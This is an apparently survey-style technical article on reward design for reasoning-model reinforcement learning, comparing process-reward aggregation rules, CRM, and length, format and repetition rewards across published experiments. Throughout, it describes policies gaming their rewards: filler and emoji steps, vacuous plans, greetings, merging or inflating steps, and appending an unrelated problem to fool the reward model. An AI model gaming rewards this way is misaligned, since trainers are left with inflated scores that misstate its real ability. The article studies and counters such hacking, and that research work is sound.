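Suppose a PRM scores each step from 0 to 1. A solution has four real steps, each scoring 0.9. A second version adds forty steps of filler, each scoring 0.2. The PRM has correctly scored the filler far below the real work. The table shows the reward each version would receive under five rules, leaving out the reward for the answer.

| Rule | Four real steps | With forty filler steps |
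|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 3.6 | 11.6 |
| Average of the scores | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Clip, with threshold 0.9 | 0 | −28 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Minimum of the scores | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Summing the step scores more than triples the reward for the padded version, because any step that scores above zero adds to the total, however poor it is.

Averaging the step scores handles this filler well, but extra copies of a high-scoring step still raise the average. Averaging also gives the policy a reason to merge its steps, because the average for a solution written as a single step is just that step's score. One favourable judgment then covers everything in the solution.

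Clip and Delta come from Gao and colleagues. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and discards anything above zero:

Clip reward for step k = min(r(q, pₖ) − η, 0)

With η = 0.9, each real step earns 0 and each filler step loses 0.7, so padding no longer increases the reward. But because no step can earn more than zero, the model can maximize its step reward by writing as few steps as possible. Only the reward for the answer encourages it to write more.

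The size of that answer reward therefore matters. Gao and colleagues gave it a weight of 5 and the step scores a weight of 1. Suppose a hard problem needs three steps, and the PRM would score each of the policy's steps 0.6. With a threshold of 0.9, Clip subtracts a total of 0.9, so a full attempt has a positive expected reward only if it succeeds more than 18% of the time. Below that rate, the policy would get a higher expected reward by writing one safe sentence and stopping. Gao and colleagues don't report this behaviour, but it follows from the formula.

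The minimum has a similar bias. It favors short solutions because adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it.

### How Delta works

Delta pays each step the difference between its own score and the next one. Write Pₖ for the PRM's score at step k of a solution with K steps. The reward is

Pₖ − Pₖ₊₁ if k < K − 1

Pₖ if k = K − 1

0 if k = K

The last step gets nothing from the PRM because the reward for the answer already covers it.

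In reinforcement learning, a step's credit normally includes its own reward and all the rewards that come after it. Under Delta, the rewards from step k onwards add up to

(Pₖ − Pₖ₊₁) + (Pₖ₊₁ − Pₖ₊₂) + … + (P_{K−2} − P_{K−1}) + P_{K−1} = Pₖ

Every term in the sum except the first cancels, so the whole solution earns P₁, the score of its first step. Each step before the last receives its own score plus the reward for the answer, and later steps cannot change that.

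In the worked example, the first three real steps of the padded version each earn 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The fourth earns 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 because filler follows it. The filler steps each earn 0, except the second-to-last, which earns 0.2. The total is 0.9, the same as for the unpadded solution.

The policy still seems to have a small incentive to delay its final step. After the fourth real step, it can write the final step or add filler first. The final step receives only the reward for the answer, while a filler step before it receives that reward plus 0.2. Applying Clip first removes this incentive because the filler's score becomes −0.7 before Delta takes differences. This is an inference from the formulas, but it would help explain why the combination did best on one of the two accuracy measures in the experiments.

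### One-word steps and emoji

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems using PPO. They first added the unmodified step scores to the reward for a correct answer. The number of steps rose sharply and accuracy fell.

One problem was to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35 and so on. The response began with the steps "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve", which scored from 0.98 down to 0.93. None of them contained a calculation. Much later, the steps shrank to a single emoji, which scored 0.20, and to the words "ready" and "nothing", which scored 0.12 and 0.13. The response's return was 146.42. No step can score above 1 and the correct answer was worth 5, so the response must have had more than 140 steps.

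Two faults contributed to that total. The PRM scored the empty opening plan far too high. It correctly scored the one-word steps low, but adding up the scores still rewarded them. Clip and Delta can fix only the second fault. Under Clip with a threshold of 0.9, for example, "Understand pattern" gets 0, the same reward as a correct calculation.

The researchers confirmed the exploit by hand-editing a solution to a math word problem. They added filler lines such as "Step done" and "Step end", repeated a middle step, or repeated the closing sentence "The answer is: 110". With the plain sum, the versions with filler lines or a repeated middle step earned far more than the original solution.

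They also tested two familiar remedies, subtracting a penalty for length and dividing each score by the number of steps. With the length penalty, the nonsense lines and the repeated middle step still had high returns. Dividing by the number of steps worked better on those two, but under both remedies, the padded version scored higher than the original when it had enough copies of the closing sentence. Presumably the closing sentence scored higher than the average step, so each copy raised the average. Clip and Delta kept the return bounded for the nonsense lines and the repeated step, and Clip lowered it further with each copy.

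The table shows percent accuracy on MATH when the model either always takes its most likely next token (greedy) or samples at a temperature of 1. Every trained model also received the reward for correct answers.

| Reward added to the answer reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| None | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Sum of step scores, after 1 epoch | 11.16 | 14.68 |
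| Standardised step scores, after 2 epochs | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Standardised step scores, after 5 epochs | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Clip, then Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

An epoch is one pass through the training questions, and runs lasted five epochs unless stated otherwise. Standardising the step scores only delayed the collapse, which was not yet visible after the second epoch.

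Clip and Delta clearly prevent the collapse, but it is less clear that they make a PRM worth having. Gao and colleagues applied the two together to six models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and compared the results with using the answer reward alone. Greedy accuracy on MATH rose by 0.2 to 0.9 points on five models and fell by 0.4 on the sixth. Sampled accuracy rose on all six, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The consistency is encouraging, but the gains are small given that a PRM is a second model to train and run. The results are also from 2024, and the models are small by present standards.

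### Letting the worst step decide

Cheng and colleagues argue that the sum, besides having no upper limit, gives credit to the wrong steps. Their example is a nine-step response from a training run, with three planning steps followed by six calculation steps. Their PRM, which can give negative scores, scored the planning steps 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, and the calculation steps 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32.

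Summing credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. The first planning step gets 2.54, so training makes it much more likely. The fourth step, which the PRM scored 0.90, gets −0.17 because of the errors that follow it. Over many responses, this teaches the policy to plan and to avoid calculating.

Their method, PURE, uses the minimum instead. If step w has the lowest score in a response of n steps, the return for step t is

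min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w

0 if t > w

The steps that led up to the worst one share the blame, and the steps after it get nothing. To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues approximate this by reweighting the scores:

rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

The code then adds up the new scores as usual. The constant T controls how strongly the lowest scores dominate, and as T approaches zero, all the weight moves to the worst step. At T = 0.1, the value used in training, the 44 new scores in the worked example add up to about 0.20, almost exactly the lowest original score.

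For the nine-step response, the reweighted scores give every step negative credit, even with T set to 1. The first wrong step gets the largest penalty, −0.32. An outcome reward would also lower the probability of every step in a failed response, but it could not identify which step was wrong.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, runs with the sum collapsed at training step 25, with or without an added reward for correct answers. By step 80, their average accuracy on five benchmarks had dropped to around 30%, below the model's 39.5% before training. Runs with the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 steps and needed about 30% as many steps as a run with verifiable rewards to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH.

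The table shows the average accuracy of the best saved version of each model. For the last column, the PRM scored every response, and a checker also had the true answers to about 10% of the problems.

| Base model | Before training | PRM alone | Verifiable rewards alone | PRM and 10% true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
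| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The combined method averaged 53.3%, but nearly all of its lead comes from AMC23, a set of 40 contest questions where it scored 82.5% and the other two methods scored 60%. On the remaining four benchmarks, the three methods average between 45.3% and 46.0%. The results from the other two base models are stronger evidence for the combination because their gains are spread more evenly across the benchmarks.

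### Three ways to hack PURE's PRM

Using the minimum did not stop reward hacking in the runs that used only the PRM. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, hacking began at step 270, when the PRM's reward rose and the share of correct answers dropped sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw the same thing in every experiment of this kind. They describe three forms of hacking, each with its own cause.

The first is thinking without solving, which the sum encourages. When asked to add trigonometric terms, one model wrote seven steps with headings such as "Simplify the Expression by Combining Constant Terms". Each step described what one might do, and the last was to add up the results, but the model never put in a number. In the terms of the earlier sections, this rationale is vacuous, although it looks careful.

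In the second case, the model wrote its whole solution as a single step. PURE treats a double line break as the end of a step, and the model learned not to produce any. The cause was a poorly chosen baseline for the advantage. An early version subtracted the average step reward of the other responses once for every step. Suppose that average is 0.1 and two responses each earn 0.6 in total. The response with two steps has an advantage of 0.4 at its first step, while the one with six steps has an advantage of 0. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by computing the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum length, which is the same for every response.

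The rationale itself might have been good in this case. One of the paper's examples is a long, ordinary attempt at a geometry problem, with no double line breaks. The hack left the PRM unable to identify which part was wrong.

The third form ended the PRM-only runs. The model stopped reasoning and wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. An ordinary PRM scores each step using only the question and the text so far, so the score can't account for the fact that nothing follows. "Thank you." contains no error as an opening step. Because the response's score is the minimum of its step scores, a response with only that step has no worse step to lower its score.

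Cheng and colleagues consider this inevitable with the current design of PRMs. They countered it by including true answers for about 800 of 8,000 problems, which was enough to keep training as stable as it was with verifiable rewards alone. A greeting always fails an answer check, so even occasional checks discourage the model from producing one. However, a run on Qwen2.5-7B with doubled process rewards still collapsed late in training, when the checker accepted long, repetitive responses as correct.

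### Rewarding a step for not going wrong

Clip and the minimum adjust the scores after an ordinary PRM has produced them. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), which trains a PRM whose scores already have the right sign and a clear relation to the final answer.

CRM treats a solution as a process that may go wrong at some step and cannot recover once it has. For each step t, the model estimates h(t), the probability that the solution goes wrong at that step given that it was sound until then. The probability that it is still sound after t steps is the product

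S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

If the solution has T steps, S(T) is the estimated probability that the final answer is correct.

To turn this into a reward for each step, Zhang and colleagues use potential-based reward shaping, a technique from 1999. It gives a learner extra rewards for progress without changing which behaviour is best. The trainer chooses a potential Φ, a number that says how promising each state is, and replaces the original reward R with

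R + γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is a discount on future rewards. A learner that wanders off and comes back gains nothing when γ is 1, because the increases and decreases cancel.

Zhang and colleagues choose Φ = log S(t), set γ to 1, and set R to 0 for the steps along the way. The reward for step t is then

log S(t) − log S(t − 1) = log(1 − h(t))

because S(t) is S(t − 1) multiplied by 1 − h(t), and everything else cancels. Since h(t) is a probability, 1 − h(t) is at most 1 and its logarithm is at most 0. The best an extra step can do is cost nothing.

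If each of the same four real steps has a 10% chance of being wrong, each earns log 0.9, about −0.105, and the solution has a 66% chance of being correct. If the policy adds forty restatements with an estimated 1% risk each, they lower the total reward by another 0.40 and reduce the estimated chance to 44%. Repetition lowers the reward even when every repeated step looks almost certainly right, whereas with the plain sum it would have increased the reward substantially.

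The shaping theorem offers little protection when CRM is the only source of reward. R is then zero everywhere, so every policy is equally good under the original reward and there is no best policy to preserve. The policy maximises the total, log S(T), which is the reward model's prediction about the answer. CRM on its own is therefore a learned outcome reward spread across the steps, and its resistance to padding comes from the sign of the step reward.

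That leaves two gaps in principle. CRM does not penalize filler that it rates as completely harmless. Like an ordinary PRM, it also estimates h(t) from the text so far, so "Thank you." could still score well if the model assigned it a low risk.

CRM learns from solutions with two labels, one for whether the answer is correct and one for the step where a failed solution first went wrong. Training raises S(T) for correct solutions. For failed ones, it lowers S(T) and raises the estimated probability of going wrong at exactly the labelled step. When Zhang and colleagues had the model pick the best of 128 answers to each MATH-500 problem, accuracy was 56.6% with all the step labels, 47.6% with a tenth of them and 38.2% with none. So CRM still depends on finding out where solutions fail, although it can manage with fewer labels.

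They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without using true answers, on each of three step-level reward models: CRM, an ordinary PRM, and PQM, which learns to rank steps against each other. With the PRM and PQM, the reward climbed quickly while accuracy fell. Responses became very long, and a measure of repeated n-grams came close to its maximum. With CRM, reward and accuracy did not diverge in this way, and accuracy on MATH-500 improved during training.

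Across six mathematics benchmarks, the final accuracies average out as follows.

| Reward | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9 |
| PQM | 36.6 |
| PURE, PRM alone | 42.2 |
| Verifiable rewards alone | 43.7 |
| CRM alone | 48.5 |
| PURE with verifiable rewards | 46.7 |
| CRM with verifiable rewards | 49.7 |

CRM's lead over verifiable rewards is surprising and deserves some suspicion. Part of it comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions. The model trained with CRM alone solved 13, the one trained with verifiable rewards alone solved 9, and the one trained with both solved 10, which suggests a good deal of luck. PURE also did worse here than in its own paper, scoring 76.0% on MATH-500 instead of 81.8%, so the training setup may have suited some methods better than others. The contrast between CRM and the two reward models that collapsed is much harder to attribute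 to chance.

### More steps or fewer

The PRMs above output a number for each step, while a generative PRM writes out its judgment, calling each step correct or incorrect and ending with a verdict on the whole solution. Rahman and colleagues trained generative PRMs with 14 billion parameters on labels from repeated checks by another language model. Their best PRM scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, ten points above the one that Cheng and colleagues used. They used a version that also explains each judgment to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning. Despite the PRM's better judgment, the policy still found exploits that depended on how the researchers counted the steps.

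One reward combined the share of correct steps with the final verdict:

reward = 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

The verdict is 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. The reward is an average, and the policy responded with step inflation, breaking simple operations into ever smaller ones so that additions took several steps. The solution to one problem grew from 19 reasoning steps at training step 80 to 39 at training step 270. The reward kept rising, but this design had the lowest accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared.

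The incentive to add steps was tiny. If one step is wrong, going from 19 steps to 39 raises the share of correct steps from 94.7% to 97.4%, which adds about 0.01 to the reward. But Rahman and colleagues trained with GRPO, which magnifies small differences in reward when all the responses in a group get the same verdict.

A second design, which Rahman and colleagues took from earlier work, produced the opposite exploit. It gives each correct step a reward of 1/K and each incorrect step −1/K, where K is the number of steps in the solution. A fully correct solution therefore earns 1 in total, whatever its length. The exploit arises because the design then standardises the rewards over all steps from all solutions to the problem.

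Suppose one fully correct solution has a single step and another has nine. The single step gets a reward of 1, and the nine steps get 0.11 each. Over all ten steps, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is about 0.27. After standardising, the single step has +3.0 and each of the nine has −0.33. A step's credit again includes the steps after it, so the first step of the longer solution ends up with −3.0. Both solutions are equally correct, but the longer one is penalised because it has more steps. The policy learned to put each solution into a single step.

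A third design, Selective Advantage, rewards or penalizes steps according to whether the final answer is judged correct, but it doesn't penalize correct steps in a failed solution or reward incorrect steps in a successful one. It reached the highest accuracy of the four, averaging 44.0% over three benchmarks, compared with 38% for verifiable rewards. Without a penalty on the number of steps, it also increased that number. The solutions became so long that the PRM marked very few of their steps as incorrect, and the selection removed almost nothing.

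The simplest design computes the reward only from the PRM's final verdict, which the PRM gives after judging every step. This design averaged 41.1% on the same three benchmarks, and the policy can't increase its reward by splitting or merging its steps.

The PRM could still be exploited in other ways. In runs without format rules, the policy attempted the assigned problem and then added an unrelated problem that it could solve. The PRM judged the added problem and gave the response a high score. The reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by rewarding only responses that had exactly one marked answer and no text after it.

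## Rewarding length, format and reasoning phrases

Some rewards for reasoning text need no reward model. A few lines of code can count the tokens in a rationale, check that it sits between the right tags, or search it for words such as "wait" and "alternatively". These checks take little compute and are consistent, but a model can usually pass them without reasoning any better. Some models have done so by repeating steps and adding blank lines.

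There are still sensible reasons to reward format and length. Tags let the checker find the final answer. The case for length comes from training runs in which length and accuracy rise together. For example, in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2025; not the Chen and colleagues who proposed REV) trained a base model with 32 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Its responses grew steadily from about 500 tokens, while its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 2.08% to 37.08%. Rewarding length therefore looks like a way to speed up the improvement.

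Within a single trained model, however, correct answers tend to be shorter than wrong ones. Chen and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,295 tokens for correct answers to MATH problems and 14,442 for wrong answers. Hard problems lead to long attempts that often fail, so length partly reflects difficulty. Chen and colleagues conclude that longer responses result from better reasoning rather than cause it.

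Growth in length can also be a false sign of progress. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward for correct answers. Its responses shrank and then lengthened again, but never beyond their starting length. The KL divergence from the base model fell as the responses lengthened, and Yeo and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty was pulling the model back to its old, longer style.

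### The cosine reward

Yeo and colleagues first introduced a length reward to control how long rationales grew. They had fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on long rationales from a stronger reasoning model, then trained them with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. The rationales kept growing until many reached the context window's limit of about 16,000 tokens. Those responses were cut off before giving an answer, and accuracy fell.

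The replacement, called the cosine reward, depends on both correctness and length. A short correct answer should earn more than a long one, to save computation. A short wrong answer should cost more than a long one, to encourage the model to keep thinking when it is unlikely to be right. For a response of L tokens in a window of L_max tokens, the reward is

r_L + ½ · (r₀ − r_L) · (1 + cos(πL / L_max))

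where r₀ is the value at zero length and r_L the value at the limit. (The formula in the paper's appendix swaps these two endpoints, which contradicts the definitions in its main text.) In most runs, a correct answer went from 2 at zero length down to 1 at the limit, and a wrong one from −10 up to 0. A response that actually reached the limit got −10.

| Share of the window used | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
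|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| One half | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| Three quarters | 1.15 | −1.46 |

Lengthening a wrong answer from a quarter to three quarters of the window raises its reward by about 7 points, far more than any correct answer can earn. The increase is the same whether the added text tries a second approach to the problem or repeats one paragraph twenty times.

A short calculation shows how widely this incentive applies. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p, and padding does not change p. Write s for ½ · (1 + cos(πL / L_max)), which falls from 1 to 0 as the response gets longer. The expected reward is then

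p · (1 + s) + (1 − p) · (−10s) = p + (11p − 10) · s

When p is below 10/11, the factor in front of s is negative, so a smaller s means a higher reward. Padding therefore raises the reward on every problem that the model solves less than about 91% of the time, as long as the response stays under the limit, and the incentive is strongest on the hardest problems.

The experiments fit this calculation. At first the cosine reward worked as intended, making length and training accuracy more stable. With more training, the 8-billion-parameter model began to lengthen its rationales on hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. The word "alternatively", which Yeo and colleagues counted as a rough measure of how often the model tried another approach, became less frequent. They also report that the pressure towards length, and the repetition with it, was greater when training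 accuracy was low.

When the reward for correct answers rose with length, from 0 to 10, rationales became much longer and the model finished within the context window less often. Rationales also became longer when Yeo and colleagues kept the penalties for wrong answers but lowered the reward for correct ones, which they interpret as learned risk aversion. For example, if the model has used a quarter of the window and correct answers earn between 9 and 10, answering has a positive expected reward once the model is about 46% likely to be right. If correct answers earn between 5 and 6, that threshold rises to about 59%.

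### Penalising repeated tokens

Yeo and colleagues dealt with the repetition by adding an n-gram penalty:

1. Start at the first token and take the run of N tokens that begins there.
2. If the same run has already appeared in the response, assign a penalty P to each of its N tokens.
3. Add the run to the list of runs seen so far, move forward one token and repeat.

If N = 3 and the text is "A B C A B C", the runs starting at the first three tokens are new. The run starting at the fourth token repeats "A B C", so the last three tokens each get the penalty. Penalties from overlapping runs do not add up, because the program sets a token's penalty to P instead of adding P each time.

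The experiments used N = 40 and P = −0.05, which is enough to stop verbatim copying from raising the reward. The models could generate up to 14,336 tokens, and at the steepest point of the cosine curve, each extra token improves a wrong answer's reward by about 0.001. The penalty for a repeated token is about 45 times as large.

Requiring a repeated run of 40 tokens spares the formulas and set phrases that any long derivation has to reuse, but it also lets a model get away with some repetition. A 20-token sentence can appear twice in a row without penalty, because the first repeated run of 40 is complete only at the end of the third copy. Like the diversity measure for whole rationales, the rule also misses paraphrase. A model that changed one word in every copy of a 30-token sentence would never trigger the penalty.

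Yeo and colleagues found that a repetition penalty worked better when applied to the repeated tokens than as a single deduction for the whole response, presumably because it marked where the repetition was. A deduction at the end lowers the credit of every token, including those in a sound first half.

Assigning penalties to individual tokens only partly solves this, because a token's credit also includes later rewards. A reward that comes k tokens later is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, a loop of 1,000 tokens penalised 0.05 each adds −50 to the credit of the response's first word, before the algorithm subtracts its baseline. With γ = 0.99, a penalty loses half its weight about every 69 tokens. The first word of a long response then receives almost none of the penalty for a loop near the end, and no token's total penalty can exceed 5.

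The reward for a correct answer needs a higher discount factor, because an early insight may lead to the answer thousands of tokens later. At γ = 0.99, an answer reward loses more than 99.99% of its weight over 1,000 tokens. Yeo and colleagues therefore modified PPO to give each reward its own discount factor. The table shows percent accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Discount for correctness | Discount for repetition | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro-1k |
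|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before reinforcement learning) | | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5 | 2.1 | 19.5 | 30.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

Discounting the correctness reward is clearly harmful. The benefit of discounting the repetition penalty is smaller. A factor of 0.999 raises the average of the four benchmarks by about one point over no discount, while 0.99 lowers it slightly. Concentrating the penalty on tokens near the repetition therefore seems to help, but these runs don't support concentrating it as much as possible.

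The evidence that the repetition penalty helps is clearer. Adding it to runs with the same cosine reward improved benchmark results and shortened rationales. After fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long rationales, Yeo and colleagues trained it with both the cosine reward and the penalty, raising its average over four benchmarks from 47.3% to 49.7%. Training from the same starting point collapsed when they used the plain answer reward. Their solution therefore needs a length reward to stop runaway length and a repetition penalty to stop the model from exploiting that reward. They note that the strength of the penalty may have to change during training as accuracy changes.

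### Counting reasoning phrases

In the discount experiments, Yeo and colleagues also found that the model used "alternatively" more often when they lowered the discount factor for correctness. It had learned to drop any approach that did not quickly lead to an answer, and its accuracy fell. Under the cosine reward, by contrast, worse reasoning had gone with less frequent use of the word.

Accuracy can also improve without an increase in reasoning phrases. In the run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B without prior fine-tuning, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.0% to 77.4%, but the model did not use "wait", "recheck" or "alternatively" noticeably more.

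Chen and colleagues tested a reward for such words directly, as one of five ways to encourage longer or more elaborate reasoning. It is

reward = min(A, 20) / 20 + correctness

where A is the number of times the response uses "however", "but", "wait", "verify" or "alternatively", and correctness is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They capped the count at 20 so that the model would not learn to produce nothing but keywords. Each keyword adds 0.05 up to the cap, so a model could collect the full bonus by writing "wait" twenty times.

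A second reward paid for length itself:

reward = L / L_max + correctness

Here a wrong answer can never earn more than a correct one, because even a wrong answer that fills the window gets 0. But when every answer in a GRPO group is wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, so training still makes the longest wrong answer more likely.

Two other methods kept the reward unchanged and selected what the model trained on. One kept only questions on which the correct responses were longer on average than the wrong ones. The other trained on the longest correct response and the shortest wrong one, but only if the correct one was longer. The fifth method excluded responses that reached the length limit before finishing, so the model was no longer penalized for them.

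All five methods made responses longer. The length bonus had the largest effect, and excluding unfinished responses had a fairly small one. Accuracy fell under every method except the keyword reward. Chen and colleagues read the outputs and found that fewer responses finished within the window as length grew, and an unfinished response has no answer to mark. The results for the two selection methods show that the choice of training examples can create pressure towards length even when the reward has no length term.

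The result for the keyword reward gives only limited support for counting phrases. Chen and colleagues present it as a curve from one setup, which shows that accuracy held up but not that the extra keywords helped. The reward may have been harmless largely because its cap left it with little effect. A rationale of several thousand tokens probably contains twenty instances of "but" and "wait" already, and once every response in a group has reached the cap, they all get the same bonus and it no longer affects the update.

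### Format rewards and blank lines

A format reward usually comes from a pattern match that checks whether the opening and closing tags are present and in the right order. The match does not test whether the text between the tags is reasoning. In principle, a model could still earn the reward if it left the reasoning block empty, filled it with a restatement of the question, or put its whole derivation in the answer block.

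Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025), in *Chart-RVR*, saw a model exploit a combination of format and length rewards. They trained models of about 3 billion parameters to answer questions about charts and to explain their answers. The basic reward was the sum of three parts, each worth up to 1:

- The format part required a reasoning block and an answer block, with the chart type and a reconstructed data table inside the reasoning.
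- The length part paid 1 for a response between 150 and 400 tokens and 0 for anything else.
- The accuracy part paid 1 for the correct answer.

Reaching the right length therefore earned as much reward as answering correctly, and was far easier. Early in training, models in some runs filled the extra space with newline characters or several identical steps. Sinha and colleagues report that this could make training collapse suddenly, and that the model never recovered because its filler maximised the length reward. They saw this collapse most often with small models that did not reliably write out their reasoning and suddenly had an incentive to write much more.

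They split the length reward into two stages, giving 0.5 from 100 tokens and the full 1 from 150, so that the model could lengthen its rationales gradually. They also withheld the reward from responses with more than five newlines in a row.

The newline check does nothing about the repeated steps, and a model could get past it by putting a full stop between the blank lines. Staging the reward is a better idea, because a reward that jumps from 0 to 1 at 150 tokens gives no credit for a real explanation of 120 tokens, and filler is the quickest way to reach the threshold. The upper limit of 400 tokens also helps because, unlike an open-ended length bonus, it caps the gain from padding. Sinha and colleagues do not report how often the filler appeared or test the two remedies separately, so their account is best read as practical advice.

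Their benchmark results show that surface rewards contribute little without more substantial ones. With only the format, length and accuracy rewards, the model scored below ordinary fine-tuning on all six chart datasets. On two of them it even scored below the untrained model with the same prompt, for example 58.58% against 69.20% on ChartFC, a set of yes/no questions. Accuracy rose on all six datasets when Sinha and colleagues added rewards for naming the chart type and reconstructing the chart's data table, both of which they could check against reference data. On PlotQA, it rose from 56.22% to 76.24%.

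Format rewards tend to stop affecting the update after a while, because all the responses in a group usually come to earn them. In *Chart-RVR*, the format reward reached its maximum very early and hardly changed afterwards. The reward may still serve as a safeguard, because a response that loses the format gets a lower score than the rest.

A trainer can also score another surface feature, the language a rationale is written in. Yeo and colleagues mention that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning became less readable when it emerged from a base model without fine-tuning. One possible response is to reward the share of words in the user's language, which would probably make mixed-language rationales less common. But filler in the right language would earn the full reward, and a model that reasoned better by switching languages would lose some accuracy or some reward.

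### Responses that run out of space

The three groups discussed so far disagree about what to do with a response that reaches the length limit. Yeo and colleagues gave it the worst possible reward, −10. That discourages endless text but makes the reward drop abruptly at the limit. A wrong answer that stops just short of the limit gets almost 0, while one a few tokens longer gets −10. Chen and colleagues excluded such responses, reasoning that an unfinished rationale may have been good, but this lets a model ramble on a hard question without penalty.

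DAPO, the successor to GRPO mentioned earlier, uses a gradual penalty. As Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) set it out in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, the trainer chooses a maximum length M and a buffer B before it. A response of L tokens then gets

0 if L ≤ M − B

(M − B − L) / B if M − B < L ≤ M

−1 if L > M

With a maximum of 16,000 tokens and a buffer of 4,000, for example, the penalty is 0 up to 12,000 tokens, 0.5 at 14,000 and 1 from 16,000 onwards. The model is therefore penalized gradually as responses approach the limit, while most responses are unaffected. The penalty does not discourage padding in responses under 12,000 tokens, and the limit is the same for simple arithmetic as for a contest problem.

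A small context window has a similar effect. Chen and colleagues began training their 32-billion-parameter model with a window of 8,000 tokens and later extended it to 20,000. At first, the base model tended to produce long stretches of repetition and gibberish. The small window cut these off early and did not prevent the later growth in useful reasoning.

### Penalties that leave too little reasoning

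Many trainers now have the opposite concern. Long rationales are expensive, and a penalty for length is the obvious remedy. The simplest version subtracts an amount for each token:

reward = R − λ · L

where R is the reward for the task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. It seems reasonable to choose a small λ so that correctness always comes first. Li and colleagues show why this fails under GRPO. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who studied repetition in training data.)

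Suppose all four responses to a hard problem are wrong, with lengths of 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 tokens. R is the same for all of them, so their rewards differ only by the penalty. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation. Both are proportional to λ, so λ cancels out. The shortest wrong answer gets an advantage of +1.34 and the longest −1.34, however small the trainer makes λ. The policy therefore learns to stop early on problems it cannot yet solve. In experiments by Li and colleagues, an additive penalty rapidly shortened responses and worsened task performance at every strength they tried.

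Penalising length only when the answer is correct is an obvious improvement, but it causes trouble on easy problems. If all the responses are correct, length again decides the whole update, and the model learns to write as little as it can while still answering correctly. Li and colleagues compared several methods after 800 training steps. Two give no reward for correct answers longer than a fixed number of tokens. Two others use a penalty from Arora and Zanette, which applies only to correct answers and depends on each response's length relative to the rest of its group.

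| Method | AIME 2024 (%) | Tokens | MATH-500 (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without length control | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Fixed limit, 4k tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Fixed limit, 8k tokens | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
| Arora and Zanette, strength 0.01 | 41.4 | 9,544 | 76.0 | 1,349 |
| Arora and Zanette, strength 0.2 | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |
| GR³ | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

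A fixed limit lowers scores by six to nine points on the hard contest problems, where the model needs the space, but has almost no effect on the easier MATH-500. The relative penalty leaves the contest results intact but lowers MATH-500 scores by 11 to 27 points. Even a strength of 0.01 does serious harm there, as expected if the strength cancels in groups where every answer is correct. Someone who tested on only one of the two benchmarks could easily conclude that the penalty was harmless.

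### Multiplying instead of subtracting

The last row of the table is the method that Li and colleagues propose, Group Relative Reward Rescaling or GR³. It multiplies the task reward by a factor that depends on length:

reward = R · 1 / (1 + α · L / L̄)

where L̄ is the average length of the responses in the group and α sets the strength. Li and colleagues used α = 0.33. A correct answer of average length then earns 0.75, one of half that length earns 0.86, and one of twice that length earns 0.60. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length, so in a group of wrong answers there is nothing to gain from brevity.

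The method also discourages long correct answers less as problems get harder. If 15 of 16 responses are correct, the average reward is about 0.70, and a correct answer of twice the average length earns less than that, so training makes it less likely. If only 4 of 16 are correct, the average reward is about 0.19, and the same long answer earns far more than that.

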